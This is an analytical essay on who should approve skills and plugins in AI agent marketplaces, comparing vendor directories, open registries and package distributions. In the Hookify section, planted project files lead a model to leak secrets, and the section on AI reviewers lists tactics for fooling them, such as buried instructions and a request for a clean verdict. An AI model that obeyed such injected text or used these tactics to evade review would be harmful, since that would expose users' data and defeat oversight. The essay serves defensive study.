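In Claude Code, a marketplace is a published list of plugins and where to fetch them, and anyone can create one. Administrators can limit staff to approved marketplaces with the strictKnownMarketplaces setting. PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml* explains that staff can add any marketplace if the setting is absent and none if it contains an empty list. The agent enforces the list on updates as well as installations, so staff can't keep using a marketplace added before the rule. In June, GitHub (2026) introduced the same setting as a public preview for its Copilot command-line tool and VS Code.

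An approved marketplace can still deliver unapproved content if its entries follow a branch. Red Hat wrote that plugin updates have no version pinning, but this is no longer true of every marketplace, if it ever was. Rubinlake's *Claude Code Plugin Marketplace Trial* notes that an entry can name a full commit hash. A company that wants to control versions as well as sources could proceed as follows:

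1. A reviewer reads a plugin at one commit.
2. The administrator copies it into the company's own marketplace, or adds an entry with that commit's hash.
3. The administrator allows only that marketplace and installs the settings file on staff computers so that ordinary users can't edit it.
4. When a new version appears, a reviewer reads the changes before the administrator replaces the copy or the hash.

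A tag is a weaker pin than a hash because the author can move it to another commit. Atlan, a data software company, gives customers a template that allows one marketplace at one tag, and tells them to replace that tag with the one their organisation has approved. It warns that the tag must appear in two matching parts of the file, because setting it in only one doesn't produce a partial pin.

Such a marketplace works much like an internal package mirror, a server on which a company keeps approved copies of npm or PyPI packages. Developers install from the mirror, so a malicious release on the public registry doesn't reach them unless someone at the company approves it. The people who run the mirror also have to remove bad copies and add security fixes. After the attack on Josh Junon's npm account, private registries kept the malicious packages that npm had deleted.

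A marketplace rule doesn't cover skills that arrive inside a downloaded project, so the company also has to control which project folders its agents trust.

Some companies already run collections small enough for people to review. Angie Jones of the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, reports that staff at the marketing company Brainlabs submit skills for human review before other employees' agents receive them. Engineers at the payments company Block share several hundred skills through an internal marketplace. One person could read 300 skills in 15 hours at three minutes each, but someone would also have to read the updates.

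### Automatic scans inside a company

Anthropic offers Enterprise customers a scan of third-party skills and plugins that their employees upload or edit. According to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*, a pass lets the skill install normally, a warning lets people use it after they acknowledge the risk, and a fail blocks it. The scan is on by default for Enterprise customers that had not chosen a setting before October 2, 2026.

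An administrator with the right permission can override a warning or block for one version, but the next version gets a new scan. The override removes the notice for everyone with access to the skill, so colleagues may not learn that the scan found a problem.

The scan does not cover skills that were already in the company's collection when the scan was turned on, skills that employees create with Claude, or MCP servers. It is also unavailable to organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American medical privacy law. A hospital with that configuration may have more to lose than most companies, but it would need another way to check a PDF converter before using it on patient records.

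Anthropic acknowledges that the scan checks for deliberate misuse and won't catch a skill that causes harm by accident. A badly designed skill could therefore pass the scan.

### The Hookify flaw

No one has published a measurement of how many malicious skills these collections admit or refuse, or publicly documented a case of an attacker getting a malicious skill into one of the three vendors' collections. The lack of known cases is much weaker evidence of safety here than it would be for ClawHub, where researchers have examined tens of thousands of skills.

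The best-documented problem concerns Hookify, which Claude Directory lists as Anthropic's own plugin. Hookify lets users write rules for their agent in text files. Pluto Security found that the plugin also read rule files from the current project and passed them to the model through a trusted channel. Someone who added such a file to a shared project could therefore influence the agent of anyone who opened the project with Hookify installed.

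Pluto tested Claude Opus 4.6 with five texts that looked like ordinary project conventions. In all five cases the model leaked secrets from the user's machine, and it never identified the text as an attack. Anthropic closed the report, saying that Hookify worked as designed and that users accept a project's instructions when they mark its folder as trusted.

That reply leaves the last approval decision to the user. Someone who trusts a folder probably means to let the agent work on its files, and may not expect a text file there to direct the agent. Hookify wasn't malicious, so a scan for malicious plugins would have found nothing. The five tests show that a plugin can be unsafe even when the directory's operator wrote it. They don't measure how often other listed plugins have similar flaws, and later models may resist such text better.

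Red Hat also describes a PromptArmor demonstration in which a malicious hook got past Claude Code's approval prompt and led to file theft. The demonstration is evidence of what an installed plugin can do, but it didn't test whether a vendor's reviewers would have accepted the plugin.

### Objections to vendor directories

Vendors have reasons to favour their partners. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic launches official Claude Code plugin directory on GitHub* (2026) reported that the directory contained Anthropic's own plugins and others from partners including GitHub, GitLab, Linear and Asana. OpenAI reserves one way of connecting servers for developers it has an established relationship with. It also expects plugins to do something its products don't already do, which could give it grounds to refuse a plugin that competes with one of its features.

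According to OpenAI's *Plugins*, a plugin may earn better placement by being useful and satisfying users. OpenAI and Anthropic both let developers appeal, and Anthropic's portal lists the rules that a failed version breaks. These safeguards help rejected developers, but outsiders can't test for favouritism without knowing how many partners and other developers apply, and how many of each are accepted. Debian's reviewers promise to cite a specific rule for every rejection, while Anthropic reserves the right to refuse a plugin for any reason.

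Vendor collections may also cover too few skills to replace open registries. NVIDIA's catalogue had more than 100 skills in August (Saladi, *NVIDIA Agent Skills*, 2026), while Jones reports that skills.sh has listed a million, about 10,000 times as many. NVIDIA's catalogue may still be large enough for its purpose, since it only aims to cover the company's own products. Anthropic and OpenAI accept outside work, but their rules exclude some legitimate uses, such as making payments.

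OpenAI says review times may vary as it expands its review process. A directory can grow faster if software makes more of the decisions, as with Anthropic's automatic publishing, but then fewer people read what users install. Anthropic limits each organisation to ten new submissions a day. This prevents one publisher from flooding the queue but doesn't limit the number of publishers.

The third complaint is that approval certifies the publisher more than the content. OpenAI requires every publisher to verify a personal or business identity, and NVIDIA's signature shows that a folder came from NVIDIA, but neither shows that the skill is harmless. NVIDIA addresses this by scanning skills to judge their content and separately signing them to prove that nobody has changed them. OpenAI also scans and reviews content, so the complaint is too strong if it means that these operators check only names.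 It is fair in that users can confirm a publisher's name or a signature but cannot check the quality of the review themselves.

### The transfer of the Agent Skills standard

On October 22, 2026, Anthropic gave the Agent Skills standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic, Block and OpenAI founded in 2025. The foundation belongs to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Anthropic transferred the standard's name, logo, GitHub organisation and web domain, according to its *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026). Companies can use the standard or contribute to it without joining the foundation.

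The transfer doesn't include Anthropic's plugin directory or create a body to review skills. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies maintain the standard as individuals, and Jones writes that a Technical Steering Committee will guide it. The committee will deal with the format that skills share. Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced three other projects the same day, including Alibaba's OpenSandbox, under the same vendor-neutral governance.

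Anthropic has proposed that the maintainers begin with numbered releases of the standard, a formal process for changing it, and security guidance for people who write and install skills. At the time of the transfer, the security guidance was only a proposal.

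## Which model skill ecosystems resemble, and who should approve

The Agent Skills standard sets the format of a skill but lets the people who run each collection decide who approves skills. The table compares the collections from the six cases. Arch has two rows because it runs two collections, and a company's own collection is listed separately from the vendors' directories.

| Collection | Who admits something new | Who accepts an update | Who holds the files | Who can withdraw them |
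|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debian | A reviewer, through the NEW queue | The distribution maintainer; for stable, the release or security team | Debian | Debian |
| Arch's official repositories | Arch's packagers | Arch's packagers | Arch | Arch |
| AUR | No person | The package's current maintainer | Arch holds the build scripts; the program usually comes from elsewhere | Arch's moderators, for the build scripts |
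| npm and PyPI | No person | The author | The registry | The registry; the author too, on npm normally within 72 hours |
| ClawHub | Software | Software | ClawHub | OpenClaw |
| Link directories | Usually no person | Whoever controls the repository | GitHub | The author or GitHub; the directory can remove only its listing |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's directories | The vendor's software and staff | The vendor's software, and often its staff | OpenAI takes a ZIP file; Anthropic ties each version to a git commit | The vendor |
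| A company's own collection | Whoever the company appoints | Whoever the company appoints | The company | The company |

The rules on withdrawal by authors come from *categorizing package registries* (2025), which draws on data about more than 70 registries. According to the same survey, human review of packages ranges from checks on packaging and policy to security vetting, and very few projects systematically read source code. The table's second column shows who could refuse a package or skill, but they may not have read it.

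### What each skill ecosystem resembles

ClawHub most resembles npm and PyPI, because no person has to approve a skill or an update. Its automated checks are stricter than theirs and more like those of Chocolatey, a collection of packages for Windows. Chocolatey puts each upload through three automated stages, one of them a VirusTotal scan, and then through human moderation. ClawHub runs comparable checks but doesn't require a moderator's decision.

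Link directories offer weaker safeguards than an ordinary open registry. Go's package system also draws on authors' repositories, but it keeps copies, and a public log lets the installer detect any later change to a version. Link directories usually have neither the copies nor the log. *skills registry threat models* (2026) describes tools that install from any git address as refusing to be a registry while acting as one.

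According to the same article, a curated marketplace is often just a file that lists other people's repositories. Its owner looked at names, descriptions and perhaps a README, but never at the files users will receive. Such a list is a link directory, even if its name includes the word "curated", because each repository's author keeps control of the contents.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's directories resemble Debian when a new plugin arrives, since the vendor's staff can refuse it, but less so once they have accepted it. A Debian maintainer can repair a package, and a distribution's security team can ship a corrected build without waiting for the upstream author, as *language registries are unstable by default* (2026) points out. The vendors' published procedures cover only accepting the author's version, refusing it or removing the plugin. Users of an approved but neglected plugin therefore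 depend on its author for repairs, as they would on npm. NVIDIA's verified skills don't fit either model well, because NVIDIA both writes and approves them.

A company's own skill collection most closely resembles a distribution, because the company decides what enters, reads the updates, holds the files and can edit a faulty skill. Many large companies already manage packages this way, moving each one through development, staging and production servers with scans and waiting periods along the way. *language registries are unstable by default* compares these systems to Debian's branches.

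### conda-forge, between the two models

A collection can have reviewers for new packages but leave updates to their authors, which is roughly how conda-forge, a volunteer collection for the package manager conda, works. Its packages start as recipes, files that contain the location of a program's source code and instructions for building it. According to conda-forge's *Staged-recipes*, every package in the collection has passed through one review stage. A contributor proposes a recipe, automated jobs test whether it builds on several operating systems, and a reviewer approves it or asks for changes. The core team votes on new reviewers.

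After approval, conda-forge creates a separate repository for the recipe, called a feedstock, and gives the contributor the right to change it. According to conda-forge's *The life cycle of a package*, a bot often prepares an update when the upstream author releases a new version, and the feedstock's maintainers decide whether to merge it, with no outside review required. Software then checks the finished package and copies it to the public channel, usually in about 15 minutes.

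If Ines's PDF converter took this route, a reviewer would read version 1.0, but Ines would then be a maintainer and could merge version 1.1 herself. conda-forge's review would probably have stopped the lookalike packages that one account posted to the AUR in October. It protects much less against an established maintainer who starts acting maliciously, or someone who steals that maintainer's login.

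conda-forge limits the damage in other ways. Each feedstock can publish only the packages on its own list, so a thief who takes over an obscure one can't release a malicious OpenSSL. Each recipe also contains a hash of the source code, and the build stops if someone has altered the source since. When a package turns out to be faulty, conda-forge labels it "broken". Package managers then stop choosing it, but the files remain at their direct address so that existing lock files still work. That suits a package that crashes. For malware, the same rule would leave the bad files available to everyone who had pinned them.

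conda-forge itself advises against using its packages where people need a high level of security. In 2025 an outside audit discovered that misconfigured infrastructure had exposed the token for the conda-forge channel to every feedstock maintainer. Anyone who found the token could presumably have published to the channel without passing the check on feedstocks. conda-forge therefore has a central point of failure, like a curated repository, and maintainers who approve their own updates, like an open registry. In return, thousands of volunteers can maintain a collection that a small team of reviewers could never keep up to date.

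### The same text on different agents

A program does much the same thing on every machine it supports, so a reviewer who understands the code can largely predict what it will do. A skill's effect also depends on the model that reads it. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) notes that skills carry no formal statement of what they require or change, and cites a result in which a mismatched model alone lowered performance by 15%. The agent matters too, because some agents enforce the skill format's optional list of tools a skill may use, while others treat it as advice or ignore it.

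A curator who tests a skill on one agent therefore can't promise how it will behave on another. The curator's judgement about malice should still hold across most agents, but a judgement about accidental harm may not. A sentence that tells an agent to send every document to a stranger is a reason to refuse the skill whichever model is used, and a reviewer can spot it without running anything. An instruction to "tidy the folder afterwards" may be harmless with one model but lead another to delete a user's work.

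### The missing work of integration

Distributions appointed maintainers mainly because tens of thousands of packages have to work together as one operating system, and somebody has to check that they fit before users get them. *Language registries are unstable by default* explains that this work led distributions to create release teams, which set up stages that a package must pass. Protection against malicious updates was partly a by-product of these checks.

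Skills need very little of this work. Pandey and colleagues describe installing a skill as copying a folder to where the agent will look for it. Nobody has to rebuild a calendar skill because a PDF skill has changed. Debian attracts volunteers because it offers them an operating system to work on, but a skill curator would have to find reviewers willing to do the security work for its own sake.

Some integration problems remain. If two installed skills have nearly identical descriptions, the model may pick the wrong one. Many skills also rely on ordinary packages. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, 2,871 of 6,309 skills declared a dependency, and 2,830 of those left at least one without a fixed version. An agent using such a skill may therefore download a package version that the curator never approved. Careful curators would have to pin the versions themselves or refuse skills that don't.

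### Agents that choose their own skills

An open registry relies on whoever installs a package to be able to judge it. *Skilldex* (2026) presents a package manager that lets an agent search for, install and remove skills in the middle of a session, without the user typing a command.

Models are poor judges of a skill's description. *skills registry threat models* reports that in the paper *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, four models chose between existing skills and adversarial variants that did the same job, and picked the variants 77.6% of the time on average. Claims such as "officially verified" made a skill more attractive, although any publisher can make them. The models were choosing from descriptions, so the figure doesn't measure how well they would audit a skill's files.

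If an open registry requires no reviewer and an agent can install skills without asking, the agent may be the only approver. AUR users often didn't read build scripts, but a person could at least have opened one and become suspicious. If the agent picks the skill with the most persuasive description, an attacker who publishes a skill also writes the only evidence used to approve it.

### The argument for approval by a curator

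The case for a curator depends on five premises:

1. Someone has to judge a skill's contents, because a verified publisher can still release something harmful.
2. Most installers won't judge the contents well.
3. One careful reading can serve everyone who installs the same files.
4. A curator will read more carefully than a typical installer.
5. Users can make their agents follow the curator's decision.

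The attacks on npm and PyPI make it hard to dispute that approvers need to judge contents, because the malicious releases came from genuine accounts and build services. Malicious skills may still be too rare to justify so much reading. Pandey and colleagues had people read every file of 140 randomly chosen skills that their software had labelled benign, and the readers found no missed threats. This supports using software to choose what a curator reads first, but it doesn't help the people who install one of the rare malicious skills.

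The evidence that installers judge badly is fairly weak, consisting mostly of anecdotes from the AUR and experiments in which models, not people, made the choices. Still, most people probably don't keep reading what they install, because it takes effort every time and almost never finds a problem.

Users can rely on a curator's review only if they receive the same files the curator read. The review fails them if the installer fetches a branch that can change after the review, or if the skill loads instructions from a website each time it runs. It also covers only the dangers that users have in common.

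The weakest assumption here is that curators read carefully. Debian's reviewers mostly check licences and packaging, and nobody in Debian noticed the xz backdoor when importing it. Skills are easier to review because a typical one is about two pages long. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) recommends that marketplaces require security review of scripts, instructions and dependencies. It also recommends that operators state clearly what a review establishes, since presenting scanned skills as vetted overstates how well they have been checked. Approval from a reviewer who only confirms a scan result gives users no more assurance than the scan itself.

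A company can enforce approval decisions by restricting its agents to approved sources. At home, an agent will often accept a skill from any git address, so a user who finds a curator's rules inconvenient can ignore them.

### The hours that review takes

In 15 minutes, a reviewer can read a skill's two pages of instructions, open any scripts and look up the packages and web addresses. At that rate, reviewing all 67,453 skills in the ClawHub dataset that Koc and colleagues released would take about 16,900 hours, or roughly a year's full-time work for nine people. A collection of 500 skills would take 125 hours, or about three weeks' work for one person.

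Curators save the most time on popular skills. If a thousand people install a skill and each reads it for 15 minutes, the reading takes 250 hours in total, while a curator's review takes 15 minutes. A reader of Brockmeier's article on cooldowns made the same argument about packages. Users outnumber developers and developers outnumber registry operators, so a decision takes the fewest hours if the registry makes it.

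But most of those thousand people wouldn't read the skill. If ten did, they would spend two and a half hours in total, and the other 990 would install it unread. The curator would then save only a couple of hours of reading. The larger benefit is that 990 people would get a skill someone has checked.

Reviewing updates can take more time than reviewing skills for admission. If each of the 500 skills changes once a month and the reviewer needs five minutes to read the changes, updates take 500 hours a year, four times as long as the first review. At the same rate, reviewing updates to all of ClawHub would take more than 67,000 hours a year, which is the work of about 37 full-time reviewers. A curator who plans only for the first review will soon have to let authors approve their own updates, as conda-forge does.

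### Objections to curators

A curator can refuse a competitor or favour a partner, and the vendors don't publish enough for outsiders to check whether it does. A scanner's error about one skill can also remove all of a publisher's other skills because, according to *skills registry threat models*, several skill registries hide everything a publisher owns when they ban the account.

Defenders of curation reply that users can choose among curators. Debian users can add other repositories, and conda lets people combine channels run by different groups. This is a good answer if the agent accepts more than one source, but two sources may offer different skills under the same name. If the installer takes the higher version number, an attacker can get a malicious skill installed by publishing it with a higher number in the less careful source. The researcher Alex Birsan documented this attack on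 package managers in 2021. An agent that uses several curators needs to tie each skill to its source.

The objection about delay is most serious for security fixes. One of Brockmeier's readers warned that language models can now quickly work out from a published fix how to attack people who haven't installed it. Another thought the urgency was exaggerated because most reported flaws don't affect his systems. A skill curator could release urgent fixes without the usual wait, as Debian's security team does. Text-only skills will seldom need this, but a flaw in a package that a skill uses may be urgent. If the curator has pinned that package, users must wait for the curator to change the pin.

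Distributions have struggled for years to package enough software. joeyh.name's *futures of distributions* describes how Debian lacked the people to package more than a fraction of the software that npm made possible, where a single program may use hundreds of small libraries. A skill curator would face the same shortage. Partial coverage can still be useful. For example, Stackage, a curated set of libraries built on the Haskell language's open registry, has been the default source for a Haskell build tool for over a decade. But Haskell programmers had a special reason to support Stackage, because incompatible libraries cause them a lot of trouble, and skill users don't have this reason to cooperate.

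An attacker can also deceive the curator, as Jia Tan deceived the maintainers of xz and then Debian. The curator then offers the malicious skill to everyone as approved. Suppose a curator has a 90% chance of noticing a malicious skill, while each of a thousand installers has a 1% chance. If the installers judge independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is above 99.99%, so they are more likely than the curator to find the problem eventually. But on average, about a hundred people would install the skill before anyone noticed, whereas the curator would usually stop it before the first installation.

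In practice, installers aren't independent, because a disguise that fools one will fool many others. Some will also notice a problem and not report it. A curator should still make reporting easy and act on reports quickly, since the curator's own check will sometimes fail. The analyst firm RedMonk reports in *Modern Software Registries are a Trust Service* (2026) that PyPI processed over 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and handled two-thirds of them within four hours. An open registry can therefore respond to malware quickly without approving anything in advance.

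### The argument for approval by the installer

The person installing a skill knows what their agent can reach. Pandey and colleagues scored skills separately for malicious intent and for exposure, meaning how much a skill could affect if something went wrong. They found 1,306 skills with high or critical exposure and a benign verdict. Four in five skills at those two levels showed no sign of a threat. Users, rather than a public curator, have to decide whether an agent with access to their particular files and passwords should have the abilities such a skill provides.

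Anthropic disclaims responsibility for the plugins in its directory, so a company that installs a bad one will probably have to deal with the damage itself. That gives the company a strong reason to be careful, and its own reviewer has no partners to favour.

Freedom is also an argument for open registries. Another of Brockmeier's readers wrote that all users of free software may decide what to upgrade and when, and that blaming them for bad choices achieves little unless someone offers a better system. Open publication also lets new authors reach users without persuading a gatekeeper. Many skills describe how one team works, so outside curators have no reason to review them.

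This assumes that someone on the user's side is able and willing to do the work. A company can appoint that person. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* advises companies to treat skills like other software dependencies, with an inventory, a security review before installation, monitoring for changes and a plan for dealing with a compromise. People at home rarely have the time or knowledge for this. They keep the right to decide, but they will usually do better by picking one careful source than by judging dozens of skills themselves.

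### What each model requires

With a curator, the user approves the source once. The curator is then responsible for reading every new skill and update and refusing bad ones. For this to work, the agent must refuse skills from elsewhere, and the curator must supply fixed files instead of a link to a branch. Automatic updates are reasonable because they deliver corrections that someone has read. The curator also needs to be able to withdraw a skill from machines that already have it, or at least warn their owners.

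Approving an open registry as a source achieves very little, because almost anyone can publish there. Someone on the user's side has to approve each skill and each version. Automatic updates bypass this approval. *skills registry threat models* reports that many tools update skills when the agent next starts, without asking again even if the new version requests access to another password or key. These tools apply the user's approval to the skill's name, when it should apply to a hash of the exact files so that any change requires a new decision. The agent can search for skills and summarise them, but it shouldn't be able to approve them.

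| Source of the skill | Who should approve the skill | Who should approve an update |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | Someone on the user's side | Someone on the user's side, for each version |
| A link directory | Someone on the user's side, for one commit | Someone on the user's side, for each new commit |
| A vendor's directory | The vendor, and also the employer if the agent handles sensitive data | The vendor if its staff read updates; otherwise someone on the user's side |
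| A company's own collection | A reviewer who didn't write the skill | A reviewer who didn't write the update |

If nobody on the user's side reads a new version from ClawHub or skills.sh, the agent should stay on the old one.

### A mixed design

A skill collection can use software to approve some skills and send others to a person. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes such rules in Zep, a system that writes skills from records of agents' completed tasks. Software checks the evidence behind each candidate skill, looks for conflicts and confirms that the skill has passed the required tests. A candidate that fails these checks waits for a person to review it. Operators can limit automatic approval to certain kinds of task and require a person to approve every skill that uses certain tools. Nobody can use an API credential, the kind of login that programs use, to approve anything.

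Zep's skills come from the records of agents' own work, so it receives fewer hostile submissions than ClawHub does. Its approach of basing approval on what a skill can access should still work for public collections, but much depends on where the operator sets the threshold. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, about 70% of skills had at least one consequential ability, such as running commands.

| Skills that a person must read | Share of the sample | Hours for a registry of ClawHub's size |
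|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 16,900 |
| Any consequential ability | 70% | 11,800 |
| Access to credentials or the network | 38% | 6,400 |
| Access to credentials | 13% | 2,200 |

These figures are rough because the sample mixes ClawHub and SkillsMP and leaves out the most and least popular skills. Reading only the skills that can reach credentials would save the most time, but it would miss version 1.1 of the PDF converter, which needs only documents and a network connection. An operator also can't rely on what authors declare. Few list any tools and the lists are often incomplete, so the operator would have to examine the files.

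The work could also be divided by popularity. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of research on skill libraries, distinguishes registries with central admission from hybrids that let individual users override the shared choice. A practical version for public skills would keep an open registry where anyone can publish and add a curated set of a few hundred common skills. Agents could install freely from the curated set but would have to ask a person before installing anything else.

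Having reviewers check a curated set of skills, and asking users to approve any others, seems the best use of a small number of reviewers. They would spend their time on the skills most people use, new authors could still publish, and an agent could never approve a stranger's work. But the curated set would need to cover most everyday requests, because people who constantly see approval prompts will start to accept them without reading. It isn't clear that 500 skills would be enough. The curator would also still decide which skills agents can install without a prompt, giving their authors a large advantage.

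### AI reviewers

The hours above assume human reviewers. When Holzbauer and colleagues had a language model briefly compare skills with the projects around them, the check cost about a cent per skill. At that price, checking the whole ClawHub dataset would cost about $675, and a thousand installers could each check the same skill for $10 in total. A full AI review would cost more, but it would still remove most of the curator's advantage in labour. An AI reviewer on the user's side can also consider what the user's agent handles. A hospital's reviewer, for example, could refuse any converter that uploads files. Cheap AI review therefore strengthens the case for approval by installers more than the case for approval by curators.

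The main doubt is reliability. Pandey and colleagues scanned 89 skills again and got the same verdict 84% of the time, with most of the changes among skills that were already suspect. They also checked 140 skills labelled benign and found no missed threats, but a sample of that size can't rule out a miss rate of about 2%. At that rate, the software would have missed roughly 125 threats among the 5,971 skills labelled benign, compared with the 338 skills it flagged. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and now outdated model, did most of the reading, so current models probably do better.

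Attackers can also write for the reviewer. *skills registry threat models* lists several methods that have worked against AI reviewers:

- The attacker places the harmful instruction beyond the point where the reviewer stops reading.
- Harmless-looking synonyms replace the words that reviewers look for.
- A checklist splits the theft into steps that each look routine.
- A message in the skill asks the reviewer for a clean verdict.

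A registry can block the first method by refusing any file too long to read in full, but the others are harder to stop. If most users rely on the same model, a disguise that gets past it once will get past it everywhere, so many separate reviews will add little to a single one. A curator's human reviewer would then be valuable because a person makes different mistakes from the model.

In their own verdicts, Pandey and colleagues normally let software raise a skill's severity by itself, but a person had to approve any reduction. A similar rule would suit a skill registry, where an AI reviewer could refuse or hold a skill but only a person could release one that it had held.

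When OpenClaw or an employer uses an AI model to review skills, it is still the approver. It chooses the model, decides which skills the model may pass without human review, and has to deal with the model's mistakes. The reviewer should also be separate from the agent requesting the skill. An agent with access to the user's files and passwords may follow an attacker's instructions when it reads them. A model with no tools can be fooled by the same text, but the worst it can do is give the wrong verdict.
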